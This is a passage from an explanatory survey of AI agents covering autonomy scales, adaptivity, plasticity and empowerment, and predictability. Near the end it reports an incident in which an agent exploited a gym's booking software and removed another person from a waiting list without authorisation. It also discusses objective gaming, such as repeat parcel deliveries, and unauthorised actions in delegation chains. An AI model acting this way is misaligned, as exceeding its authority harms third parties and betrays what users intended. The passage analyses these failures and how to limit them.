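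Luck and colleagues treat this kind of autonomy as absolute: an agent either can generate goals or cannot. They accept independence from others as a practical substitute because it comes in degrees. For example, they describe an approach by Barber and Martin that measures an agent's autonomy by its share in making a decision. The agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, less if it decides with others, in proportion to their number, and none if it only takes orders. Luck and colleagues write that it matters little what we call autonomy as long as it provides the robustness and flexibility we want.

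### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential ten-level scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person makes all the decisions. Near the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the next level, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the level after that, it reports only if asked. At the top, the person has no part in the decision.

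Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they keep the same model, tools and computer at every level and give the agent the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, summarise the full scale, which runs as follows:

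- operator: the user plans and runs the work, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked, or completes a line of code
- collaborator: the agent drafts a plan that the user edits directly, they divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time
- consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks which literature to explore further, and the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over
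- approver: the agent involves the user only when the consequences are serious
- observer: the agent plans and acts with minimal involvement, and the user's main power is to shut it down in an emergency.

On this account the level is a decision for the developer. An excellent agent can sit at the operator level if it has to wait for instructions, and a mediocre one can run without supervision on a simple, well-defined job. This is useful because it means that progress in AI does not by itself force anyone to give up control. (People and agents can also move between levels during a task.)

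### What a single scale hides

Ability and permission are easy to confuse when a single scale measures autonomy. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give each agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what its organisation allows it to do. The permission rating cannot exceed the ability rating. An agent that can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal may be allowed to act only under supervision, with a person approving its actions or able to undo them. They compare this to a capable employee who may still need a signature. The right level of permission also depends on the job. A coding agent's changes to a shared code repository are reversible, but an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process may do something irreversible.

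Many measurements of autonomy don't make this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that most evaluations of autonomy in AI agents rely on capability benchmarks. It describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on which a system with restricted autonomy can do a single automated task, one with partial autonomy can do a range of tasks, and one with full autonomy can do all tasks without oversight. The lower levels measure only the range of tasks a system can do, so a thermostat that nobody has touched for ten years would be near the bottom, while a versatile assistant that asks before every action could be well above it.

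Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its sums. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The second agent could do more damage with one wrong action, but an autonomy rating alone would not show this.

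Scales can even rank the same agents in opposite orders. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses six levels proposed by Mirsky, from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. The paper places its language-model agents at L2 because they sent emails, ran commands and managed files without help, but could not reliably tell when they should defer to their owners. If their developers taught them to hand over difficult cases, they would move up Mirsky's scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale they would move down or stay put, because their users would have more to do. Both rankings are defensible, since Mirsky's scale places agents higher for judging their own limits well, while Feng and colleagues' scale is based on how much the user takes part.

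One response is to rate several qualities separately. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions, including cognitive autonomy, social agency and self-awareness. But some of its subdivisions, such as memory across sessions and the use of tools, are abilities that an agent could gain while a person still approved everything it did. More ratings help only if each one measures a single thing. And because an agent's autonomy depends on the matter in question, even a good scale has to be applied to one matter at a time. For example, the delivery robot's owner might be an observer when the robot chooses a route and an operator when it spends money.

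### A contractor, a trading program and a broad instruction

Suppose a homeowner hires an electrician to rewire the kitchen. The homeowner sets the goal and the electrician decides where to run the cables, so the electrician has executive autonomy over that decision. The electrician is self-sufficient in doing the work but depends on the homeowner for access to the house. The electrician is also autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense, because much of the skill comes from years of practice. The electrician took the job for personal reasons, such as earning money, and could have refused it, which is what matters for Luck and colleagues. The electrician therefore meets all of these criteria while working towards somebody else's goal. This suggests that an agent can receive a goal from another party and still be autonomous, although the electrician has other goals as well.

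Definitions of autonomy disagree about a scripted trading program, which buys and sells according to rules that people at a trading firm wrote, without anyone approving its individual orders. Feng and colleagues designed their scale for systems that include an AI model, but its criterion of user involvement would put the program at the highest level, with the firm's staff as observers. The program has no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's definition, because it learns nothing from the market. Lee and colleagues also deny it autonomy, and would describe a market full of such programs as a society of the firms that run them. These verdicts are compatible on the relational view, because the program is autonomous from the firm's staff about when to place each order, within the rules, but has no autonomy from its programmers about the trading strategy.

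A language-model agent that receives Feng and colleagues' request about generative AI and then works alone resembles the contractor more closely. The request leaves the agent to choose the questions, the sources and the form of the answer. Lee and colleagues accept that an autonomous agent may receive a high-level goal from its user, as long as it makes most of the decisions itself. The language-model agent is not fully self-sufficient, since it may reach a website that requires the user's password. Its executive autonomy also depends on the program around the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that this program can include checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. Removing the checkpoints would make the agent more autonomous without changing the model.

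Russell and Norvig's test is difficult to apply to this agent because most of what it brings to the task comes from earlier training. If that training counts as the model's own experience, the agent depends very little on its designers. If it counts as knowledge the developers put in, an agent that remembers nothing after the task is closer to the dung beetle, though it starts with far more knowledge. The first reading is more natural when comparing the model with hand-written code, and the second when asking whether the agent will cope with something its developers never anticipated. Within a single task, the agent can at least use the result of one search to change the next.

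There is also little evidence that such an agent has motivations in Luck and colleagues' sense. Language models turn down some requests, as the electrician might. But a motivation should give an agent a reason to make an effort, and the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not work harder for the outcomes they had ranked highly.

### Can an agent with installed goals be autonomous?

Unlike the contractor, who has their own reasons for taking the job, a machine gets its goals from its designers or users. One could object that such a machine is never autonomous, because everything it does ultimately carries out somebody else's wishes. Motivations do not obviously answer this objection. Luck and colleagues introduced them partly to stop a regress in which one agent gets its goals from a second, which gets them from a third, and so on. But they describe motivations as innate, and a designer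 installs a robot's innate motivations, so the regress seems to end with the designer.

One reply is that people did not choose their basic drives either. Nobody decides to feel hunger, and upbringing shapes many other desires, so if installed motivations rule out autonomy, they rule it out for people too. This reply works against anyone who requires an agent to have created all its own goals, but it does not quite answer the objection as Castelfranchi might put it. A designer, unlike evolution, has wishes, and may have installed a goal precisely to get certain behaviour. The closer human comparison is someone whose desires another person deliberately planted, and many people would doubt that this person acts autonomously.

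Sanchis's answer is to add chance. In his model, an agent is autonomous about some attribute, such as moving between computers, only if it can choose among several ways of using it in a partly non-deterministic way. He built a program that visits computers on a network and collects the names of logged-in users. A deterministic component first picks one of two ways to travel. A random component may then keep that choice, replace it with random travel or make the program stop where it is. Sanchis says the agent would be a simple program without the random component, which prevents any command from fully determining what the agent does. Chance does reduce the designer's control over particular actions, but it supplies no goals, and the designer still sets the odds. The electrician would not seem more autonomous for tossing a coin to decide where to put the sockets. Requiring chance would also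 make every autonomous agent unpredictable by definition.

An agent might become autonomous by revising its goals. People sometimes change their deepest aims after an illness or a new job, and a sufficiently capable machine might too, but it would need a standard for deciding which revisions were improvements. If a designer installed that standard, the objection applies to it too, and without a standard the changes are arbitrary. Another agent can also cause a change of goals. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post about the work of Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, describes how one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that suits the first, even if it is not in the second agent's interest. The new goal may replace an older one, but this hardly makes the second agent more autonomous.

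A better reply is that choosing an agent's goal is different from making its decisions. Luck and colleagues say that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, although a designer can shape its behaviour in advance through its motivations. This shaping can leave more or less for the agent to decide. The trading program's programmers settled what it would do at each price. A designer who gives a robot the goal of keeping a house tidy has not decided where the books should go, and may never have seen the house. The robot has no autonomy from its designer about whether tidiness matters, but it can have considerable autonomy about where to put the books.

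The objection is therefore right about a machine's ultimate goals, at least while its designers choose them, but the machine is still autonomous about more particular matters. Those may be more important to the people in the house, who can know exactly what goal the designers installed and still not know whether the robot will throw away a pile of old letters.

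## Adaptivity: changing with experience

A robot that tidies a house with the same goal all year may put the books in a different place in December than it did in January, because it has learned where people look for them. People call this robot adaptive, but they may also use the word for one that only steers around a chair. In *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, Smith, Sanders and Winter found no precise definition of adaptivity in the literature, although many systems of agents depend on adaptivity.

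### Getting better and getting back on course

Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, calls an agent adaptive if it becomes better at achieving its goals with experience. The coffee robot that moved to a new house meets this definition because it scored more points per trip once it had learned how often the study door was really open. Maes describes a continuum of adaptivity, from coping with small, short-term changes in the environment to improving behaviour in ways that last.

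Smith and colleagues instead define adaptivity by how a system recovers from a disturbance. They borrow an idea from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who studied networks that repair themselves. A state of a system and its environment is "legitimate" if the system behaves as intended in it. Once in a legitimate state, the system stays in legitimate states until an outside event, Z, pushes it out. The system is Z-adaptive if it then always returns to a legitimate state in a finite number of steps, assuming that Z does not happen again. If it never needs more than n steps, it is n-Z-adaptive. An agent that interacts with an environment must also have at least one way to recover that does not depend on somebody undoing the disturbance.

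One example is a program that sends requests to either of two servers. If the server it is using fails while the program is idle, the program can recover in one step by switching to the other. If the server fails while the program is waiting for a reply, the program waits forever, so it is not adaptive to that event. A time limit on waiting would fix this. A program that could only call for a repair would not be adaptive either. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that finds the study door shut is adaptive if it turns back and takes the long route, but not if it can only wait outside until somebody lets it in.

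The number of steps depends on how detailed the description of the system is. If the program also has to log in to the new server, it needs more than one step, so Smith and colleagues compare systems only at the same level of detail.

Simple devices can be adaptive under one of these definitions and not the other. A thermostat that brings a room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window seems to be adaptive in Smith and colleagues' sense, as long as the heater is powerful enough. It is not adaptive in Maes's sense, because it takes as long to do this the hundredth time as the first. Smith and colleagues treat learning as a special case of recovery, in which the outside event is the start of training and the legitimate states are those where the agent has learned well enough. Their step count can also be used to check for improvement, since an agent that learns from a disturbance should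 recover from the next one in fewer steps.

### Reacting, learning and changing goals

An agent reacts when it responds to its present observation by a fixed rule, as the thermostat does. It learns when earlier experience leads it to respond differently to the same observation and it does better as a result. A robot that stops when it sees a shut door is reacting, but if it starts avoiding that door on weekday mornings because it has usually found the door shut then, it has learned.

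This distinction is not entirely firm, because a policy already covers every possible history. As a learning robot gains experience, its history gets longer but its policy stays the same. Smith and colleagues make the same point about programs in general. If one views a program as a machine that moves between states, it never changes what it is capable of doing. Even a machine-learning system only reaches a state in which different actions are possible, so they call the change in its behaviour "illusory".

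In practice, we can still ask how much of the past affects the agent's response to the present, and for how long. The toilet paper policy depends on the last 20 days of prices, so it adjusts to a general rise in prices, but older prices have no effect on it. That puts it near the short-term end of Maes's continuum.

An agent's immediate goal can change as a reaction to its current state. When the robot with motivations for tidiness and for staying charged stops tidying to recharge, its immediate goal changes, but it would do the same tomorrow with the same charge. Maes also expects an agent's goals to vary over time in this way. A deeper change would alter the motivations themselves, for example by reducing the strength of tidiness from 0.5 to 0.1.

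This deeper change is hard to call adaptation, because adaptation means doing better and the change replaces the standard for "better". The robot would be worse at keeping the house tidy but better at serving its new motivations. The difference also matters to the owner, because a robot that learns may find an unexpected way to tidy the house, while one that revises its motivations may stop tidying it.

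### The wasp and the frozen model

Each time somebody moves the sphex wasp's caterpillar, the wasp reacts by bringing it back to the burrow entrance, and then inspects the burrow again. If a legitimate state is one with the caterpillar at the entrance, the wasp recovers from the disturbance in a few steps. Smith and colleagues' definition assumes that the disturbance does not happen again, so the wasp passes their test after one interference, but the test does not apply to the next thirty. The wasp plainly fails Maes's definition, because a wasp that learned would drag the caterpillar straight in after the second or third attempt.

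A language-model agent is a harder case because it can adapt during a task even when its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, are fixed. Training sets these weights, and developers often freeze them before people use the model. The text that the model receives, called its context, still grows during a task. If a website returns an error, the agent can use another source and avoid the broken site for the rest of the task. It has then improved with experience, at the short-term end of Maes's continuum. When the next task starts with an empty context, the agent will try the broken site again.

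*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026) is a write-up of a talk by David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Abel uses "plasticity" to mean how much an agent's observations influence its actions. He suggested that a language model might be highly plastic within one context, but that its plasticity over weeks or months would be zero if nobody updated its weights.

This holds for a model that starts every task afresh, but not if the surrounding program keeps a file of notes that the model writes during one task and the program adds to its context at the start of the next. A note from March that a website is unreliable can then change what the agent does in June, even though the weights are the same. In Smith and colleagues' terms, freezing the weights fixes the rule by which the machine moves between states, but the state can still change. Predicting whether such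 an agent will behave next month as it does today therefore requires looking at everything that is kept from one task to the next.

Whether the agent is adaptive in Maes's sense also depends on what it writes. If the website was down for only an hour, the note will keep the agent away from a good source for months. Experience will have changed the agent's behaviour but made it slightly worse at its job.

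### When a rational agent has to experiment

Suppose the delivery robot needs somebody to open a door on every trip, and scores one point each time it gets through. When it asks in the kitchen, the probability that somebody helps is 0.6. It has never asked in the living room and treats every probability of help there between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it gives its first request there a 0.5 chance of success. A robot that looked only one trip ahead would always ask in the kitchen and never find out whether the living room was better.

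Now suppose the robot asks in the living room once and then commits to one of the rooms. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of help after a number of attempts is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). If somebody helps, the estimate for the living room rises to 2/3 and the robot stays with it. If nobody does, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the robot goes back to the kitchen. Both results are equally likely, so each later trip is worth ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6, or about 0.633 points. Over n trips, the robot expects

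0.5 + 0.633 × (n − 1) points, against 0.6 × n for always asking in the kitchen.

The two are equal at four trips, and the experiment is better for any larger number. At ten trips, it gives 6.2 points against 6.0.

The robot can do better by changing rooms in response to a refusal. If it asks in the living room until the first refusal and then returns to the kitchen, its expected score over four trips is 2.43 points, compared with 2.40 for the kitchen alone. Over ten trips, its expected score is about 6.26. It would do slightly better still if it stayed in the living room after one refusal that followed a long run of successes.

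Exploitation means using the best option known so far, and exploration means trying others in case they are better. Maes lists the choice between them among the basic problems of learning from experience. In the example, the choice depends on the number of remaining trips. With three left, a rational robot asks in the kitchen and learns nothing. A rational agent needs to adapt only if it has something useful to learn and enough time left to use it. The calculation also assumes that a failed experiment loses no more than a point. An agent whose experiments could hurt somebody would need limits on what it may try.

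### Holding on to what one has learned

A learner also has to decide how long to keep relying on old experience. Suppose that, after the coffee robot's first 200 trips in the new house, the household starts always leaving the study door open, and the robot checks the door on every trip. Because the robot gives each past trip equal weight, including the ten that stand for its designer's figure, it needs another 127 trips before its estimate passes 70 per cent and it returns to the short route.

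A robot that counted only the last 20 trips would switch after about nine or ten, but it would also be easier to mislead. While the door was still open only half the time, the robot would by chance find it open on 15 or more of its last 20 trips about 2 per cent of the time, and it would take the short route for no good reason. It would also forget anything that happens less often than once every 20 trips.

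This is a small case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, which Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg studied in the 1980s. A learning system has to change enough to learn new things but stay stable enough to keep what it already knows. In the blog post *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel (2025) traces the word "plasticity" to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a structure "weak enough to yield to an influence" but too strong to yield all at once.

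Artificial neural networks can also become too rigid. Researchers have found that networks trained on one task after another can gradually lose their ability to learn. They changed the task by, for example, shuffling the labels in the training data or switching from one Atari game to the next. In this research, "plasticity" usually means the ability to learn something new, but Abel and his co-authors define it more broadly and precisely.

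### Influence in both directions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment, which is how much its actions influence its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will observe.

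Both measures use bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a coin lands heads with probability x, the uncertainty is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

which is about 0.81 bits for x = 0.75 and zero for a coin that always lands the same way. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish an agent that controls a light from one that copies it.

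To separate the directions, Abel and colleagues use directed information, which the information theorist James Massey defined in 1990 for two parties who send each other messages in turn. Take n steps, with an observation O followed by an action A in each. The agent's plasticity is

P = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), over i = 1 to n

where the bar means "given". Each term is the number of bits that the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. Empowerment reverses the roles:

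E = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ₋₁ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), over i = 2 to n

and counts what the agent's actions so far reveal about its next observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. (The sum starts at 2 because no action comes before the first observation.)

An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, acts entirely at random, or follows a timetable regardless of what it sees. Abel and colleagues also extend the definition to any stretch of time, so one can ask how much last week's observations influenced today's actions. They condition on everything that happened before that stretch, because an earlier event could otherwise cause both an observation and an action and make it look as if the observation had influenced the action.

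They then show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In their setting, agents and environments are both rules that turn a history into probabilities, for the next action in the agent's case and the next observation in the environment's. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns either kind of rule into the other. The environment's "actions" are the agent's observations, so the environment's influence on the agent is, by definition, the same sum as P. The agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity for the same reason.

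If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, each player's bets are the other's observations, and Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. With more chips, Alice can make more different bets, which gives her more ways to influence Bob and gives Bob more to respond to. The result also means that both quantities depend on the environment as well as the agent. If an agent's actions have no effect on its environment, the agent has zero empowerment, however capable it is.

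### A limit on the sum

The main theorem limits the sum of plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of actions and observations. Its proof has three steps. Massey and Massey had shown in 2005 that the two directed quantities add up to the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences, and Abel and colleagues extend this to any stretch of time, so

E + P = I(O ; A)

given what happened before. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty of either sequence, because learning one thing cannot remove more uncertainty about another than there was. And a sequence of k symbols from a set of size m has at most k × log₂ m bits of uncertainty. It follows that

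E + P ≤ the smaller of k(O) × log₂ |O| and k(A) × log₂ |A|

where k(O) and k(A) are the numbers of observations and actions in the stretch, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions.

(Abel and colleagues write the numbers of symbols as b − a and d − c, for intervals that run from a to b and from c to d. They define these intervals to include both endpoints, so each count should be one higher. Under the printed formula, a single observation and a single action could carry no information. The proof works with the corrected count.)

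Suppose a robot receives one of four possible observations and takes one of two possible actions at each step. Each observation carries up to 2 bits and each action up to 1 bit, so over ten steps the limits are 20 bits for observations and 10 bits for actions. The sum of the robot's plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed the smaller limit, 10 bits.

If the environment produces random symbols and an agent repeats each one back, the agent's plasticity is at its maximum and its empowerment is zero. The reverse is true if the agent produces the random symbols and the environment repeats them.

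### The light switch

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the corridor, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely. In a simplified version, an agent looks at a light and then sets a switch to on or off. With probability p, the light matches the switch at the next step. Otherwise, it is on or off with equal probability.

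Suppose the agent sets the switch by tossing a coin of its own. The light then matches the switch with probability p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2, because the environment's coin toss agrees with the switch half the time. The agent's influence on the light is 1 − H((1 + p)/2) bits per step. An agent that instead sets the switch to whatever the light last showed has no empowerment, because its action adds nothing to what the last observation already revealed. Its plasticity is H((1 + p)/2) bits per step, the part of the light's behaviour that its own last action did not settle. (Both figures leave out the first step.)

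| Chance p that the light obeys | Empowerment of the coin-tossing agent | Plasticity of the copying agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | about 0.19 bits | about 0.81 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Influence is not proportional to p. If the switch controls the light half the time, the agent has less than a fifth of a bit of influence, because the light would match the switch half the time even if the switch had no effect.

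Control can also prevent learning. Abel and colleagues imagine that the environment's coin slowly becomes biased. A mouse that stays where it controls the light will never notice. A delivery robot that always props the study door open will never learn how often the people in the house would leave it open.

Some agents can increase both plasticity and empowerment without violating the theorem. In a room where p is 0.5, an agent that copies the light half the time and tosses a coin otherwise has about 0.14 bits of each per step, so their sum is far below the limit of 1 bit. If the agent moves to a room where p is 0.7 and copies the light 70 per cent of the time, both rise to about 0.21 bits. In the paper, Abel and colleagues write that the trade-off is always present to some extent. According to Hadi, Abel was more cautious in his talk, saying that an agent with little of either could increase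 one without losing any of the other, and that the tension matters only near the limit.

Many practical agents are probably far below this limit. A robot with 1,000 possible motor commands has a limit of about 10 bits per step if its camera can deliver at least as much, and few robots use nearly that much variety. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) considers a case where the limit may be tighter because everything that links an agent's observations and actions has to pass through one channel of fixed capacity. Influence in both directions then has to share that capacity, however many symbols the agent could see or produce.

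### What the bits measure

Plasticity and empowerment measure influence, which can be high without benefiting the agent. The robot that asks in the living room once and then commits makes only one decision that depends on what it has observed. Both results were equally likely, so its plasticity over ten trips is exactly 1 bit, and it gains 0.2 points by experimenting. An agent that copies a randomly flickering light for ten steps has 10 bits of plasticity but gains nothing, so only the robot is adaptive by Maes's definition.

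*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes experiments with agents that pursue plasticity for its own sake. In a simulated grid of 35 cells, an agent could cross one bridge to a room where it could move freely, or another to a room where every action sent it to a random cell. It headed for the random room, because more unpredictable observations give an agent more to respond to. In a smaller environment with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The work is preliminary, and Lucas and Precup note that their method does not maximise exactly the quantity that Abel and colleagues defined. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a high plasticity score as a sign of good learning.

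The score also does not separate learning from reacting. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore proposes reporting plasticity next to a measure of how much the agent has updated itself, such as the change in its parameters or the number of learning steps. This helps with an agent that learns by changing its weights. For a language-model agent with frozen weights and a file of notes, the change in parameters would be zero, however much the notes altered its behaviour. Abel and colleagues suggest a more flexible solution. They would measure how much observations influence the agent's internal state or its choice of policy, instead of its actions. One could then include the notes in the internal state.

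An agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its past actions already determine everything it observes. This is why the copying agent has no plasticity when the switch always controls the light, although it responds to the light at every step. The result is awkward for a measure of adaptation, because a robot that finds its way out of a maze by trial and error has learned something even if nothing in the maze happens by chance. Abel and colleagues reply that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so there was nothing for the agent to respond to. They add that it may still look random to an agent that forgets part of its history. One could also treat the maze as a random choice from many possible mazes. The robot would then learn from its early observations which maze it was in, and its plasticity could be positive. The measured plasticity therefore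 depends on what one assumes could have been different.

Empowerment has the same problem because it mirrors plasticity. If an agent's policy involves no chance, its past observations determine its actions, so its actions add no information about what comes next. A robot that reliably delivers coffee by a fixed policy has zero empowerment on this measure, although it affects the house. Klyubin and his colleagues avoided this by taking the maximum over everything the agent could have done, which measures potential control. Abel and colleagues' general definition also allows such a maximum, but their theorem applies to a particular agent in a particular environment, so it does not limit what the agent could do under a different policy. They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. A thermostat with a fixed rule would pass this test if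 judged by its potential empowerment, but not if judged by its actual empowerment.

Empowerment differs from autonomy. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. The car doesn't choose where it goes in either case. Conversely, a delivery robot locked in a cupboard could be free to choose all its own tasks but able to affect almost nothing. An agent with high plasticity may also have low autonomy from its environment, as in the case of a robot that turns towards every new noise.

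Empowerment is also different from stability. An agent that ignores everything it sees may hold on to old lessons perfectly and still have no control over what happens next. Lucas and Precup describe the new theory as recasting the stability–plasticity trade-off as one between empowerment and plasticity, but Abel and colleagues are more careful and leave defining stability to later work.

The tension between plasticity and empowerment can ease when they are measured over different intervals. An agent could copy the random light for ten steps and then spend ten steps tossing coins to set a light that always obeys. Its plasticity would be high in the first ten steps and its empowerment high in the second ten, although the limit for all 20 steps would still apply to the total. Hadi reports that the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik saw a similar pattern in many animals, which learn a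 great deal and control little when young, then learn little and control a great deal as adults. Abel thought that effective exploration also happens in stages, since an agent must first cause something informative to happen and then respond to it. In simulations of a choice between two uncertain options, agents that chose more randomly had lower plasticity, because their actions depended less on what they had observed.

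A designer could use such stages deliberately, for example by having a new delivery robot watch the household for a week before it rearranges anything. But a robot that stopped watching after that week would be like the mouse that controls its own light, and would not notice when the household's habits changed.

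## Predictability: what can be foreseen of an agent

A robot that has stopped learning can still be hard to predict. If it tossed a coin at every doorway to choose its direction, nobody could say which way it would turn, even though nothing it saw would affect its behaviour. A robot that learns all year may still bring the coffee on time every morning, so an agent's predictability depends partly on what the observer is trying to foresee.

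An observer may want to predict the outcome an agent will produce, the limits it will keep to, or the particular actions it will take. The owner of the delivery robot might know that the coffee will reach the study, that the robot will never go down the stairs with a hot drink, or that it will turn left at the kitchen door. The owner can know one of these without knowing the others. If a locked gate blocks the top of the stairs, the owner can be sure the robot will stay off them without knowing where it will be at noon.

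### Predicting a strong chess player

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, the observer works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer meant it to, which is how most people predict a thermostat. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever is rational given them. Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Even its designers could not follow the program closely enough to predict its play, but anyone who knew chess could try to predict it by working out the best move.

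The intentional stance predicts the exact move when the best one is obvious, such as recapturing a queen. It usually cannot do this for a much stronger player, because an observer who could name all of a champion's moves in advance could play as well as the champion. But the observer can still predict who will win. Under the usual Elo formula for chess ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of

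1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. This is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and about 0.99 for a lead of 800. As the stronger player improves, the result becomes more certain, while the weaker player finds the moves harder to foresee.

A player's actions probably become easier to predict as the player improves from beginner to the observer's own level, and harder to predict only after passing that level. Beginners are hard to predict because they overlook things in no particular pattern.

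An agent can also surprise an observer simply because it has evidence that the observer lacks. Suppose the coffee robot hears a slam on one morning in ten. The study door is open on 20 per cent of those mornings and on 90 per cent of all mornings. A robot that ignores slams always takes the short route, so its owner can predict the route every time but gets cold coffee on one morning in ten. A more rational robot takes the long route after a slam. If the owner cannot hear the slams, the route will surprise them on one morning in ten, but the coffee will be cold only when the door is shut without a slam, which happens on 2 per cent of mornings. The robot's greater rationality therefore makes its actions harder to predict but their outcome easier to predict.

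### When the goal leaves something out

A chess player's surprising moves are harmless because they all obey the rules of chess. Outside a game, how an agent reaches its goal can matter as much as the goal itself, and the intentional stance lets an observer predict success only at the goal the agent actually has. If the delivery robot earns one point per delivery, an observer can be confident that a good planner will score highly, but may not foresee that it will do so by delivering the same parcel repeatedly.

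A less capable agent might never find such a trick. Suppose that one in every 100 plans open to a robot scores higher on the performance measure than all the ordinary plans, but does something its owner would hate. The robot carries out the highest-scoring plan it finds, so it will carry out a bad plan if it finds one. The chance of that is about 5 per cent if it considers five random plans (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 87 per cent if it considers 200. If the measure had included everything the owner cared about, a longer search would only have helped. An owner who has seen only the weaker robot's good record also has little warning of what the stronger one will do.

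Something similar seems to have happened in August 2026, when a man in Australia asked an agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. According to The Indian Express, the agent, which used software called OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude model, exploited flaws in the gym's software. It made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. The man had not authorised it to use any means necessary to get him a place.

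The user could have foreseen that the agent would try to improve his position on the list. But if position is all that counts, removing the next person is just as good as waiting for that person to cancel. A human assistant would have understood that the request ruled out removing anyone, although nobody had said so. This is one user's account of one event, so it shows that an agent can do this but not how often agents do. We also can't tell from it whether the agent failed to recognise the limit or recognised it and went ahead.

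The man could not have listed every method he wanted to forbid, because he would have had to think of them all first. A limit on what the agent can do avoids this problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. They want the restrictions built into permissions and separate checks that the agent cannot waive. The gym's software, for example, could have refused every request to change another member's booking, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. (Designers can sometimes prove that a limit will hold, given a model of the environment.)

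Pan and colleagues also describe experiments in which agents delegated work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of the work. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay within its authorised limits.

### Measuring more than success

Most tests of AI agents report only how often they succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to propose twelve other metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They fall into four groups:

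- consistency: whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money
- robustness: whether the agent succeeds as often when its tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user rephrases the request
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two
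- safety: how often the agent keeps to rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious its violations are.

"Predictability" here covers only how well an agent judges its own success. The consistency metrics are closer to what an observer needs to foresee the agent's outcomes and actions, and the safety metrics to what they need to foresee its limits.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, provided 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

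Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records of each attempt to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

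### Why an agent that always fails is consistent

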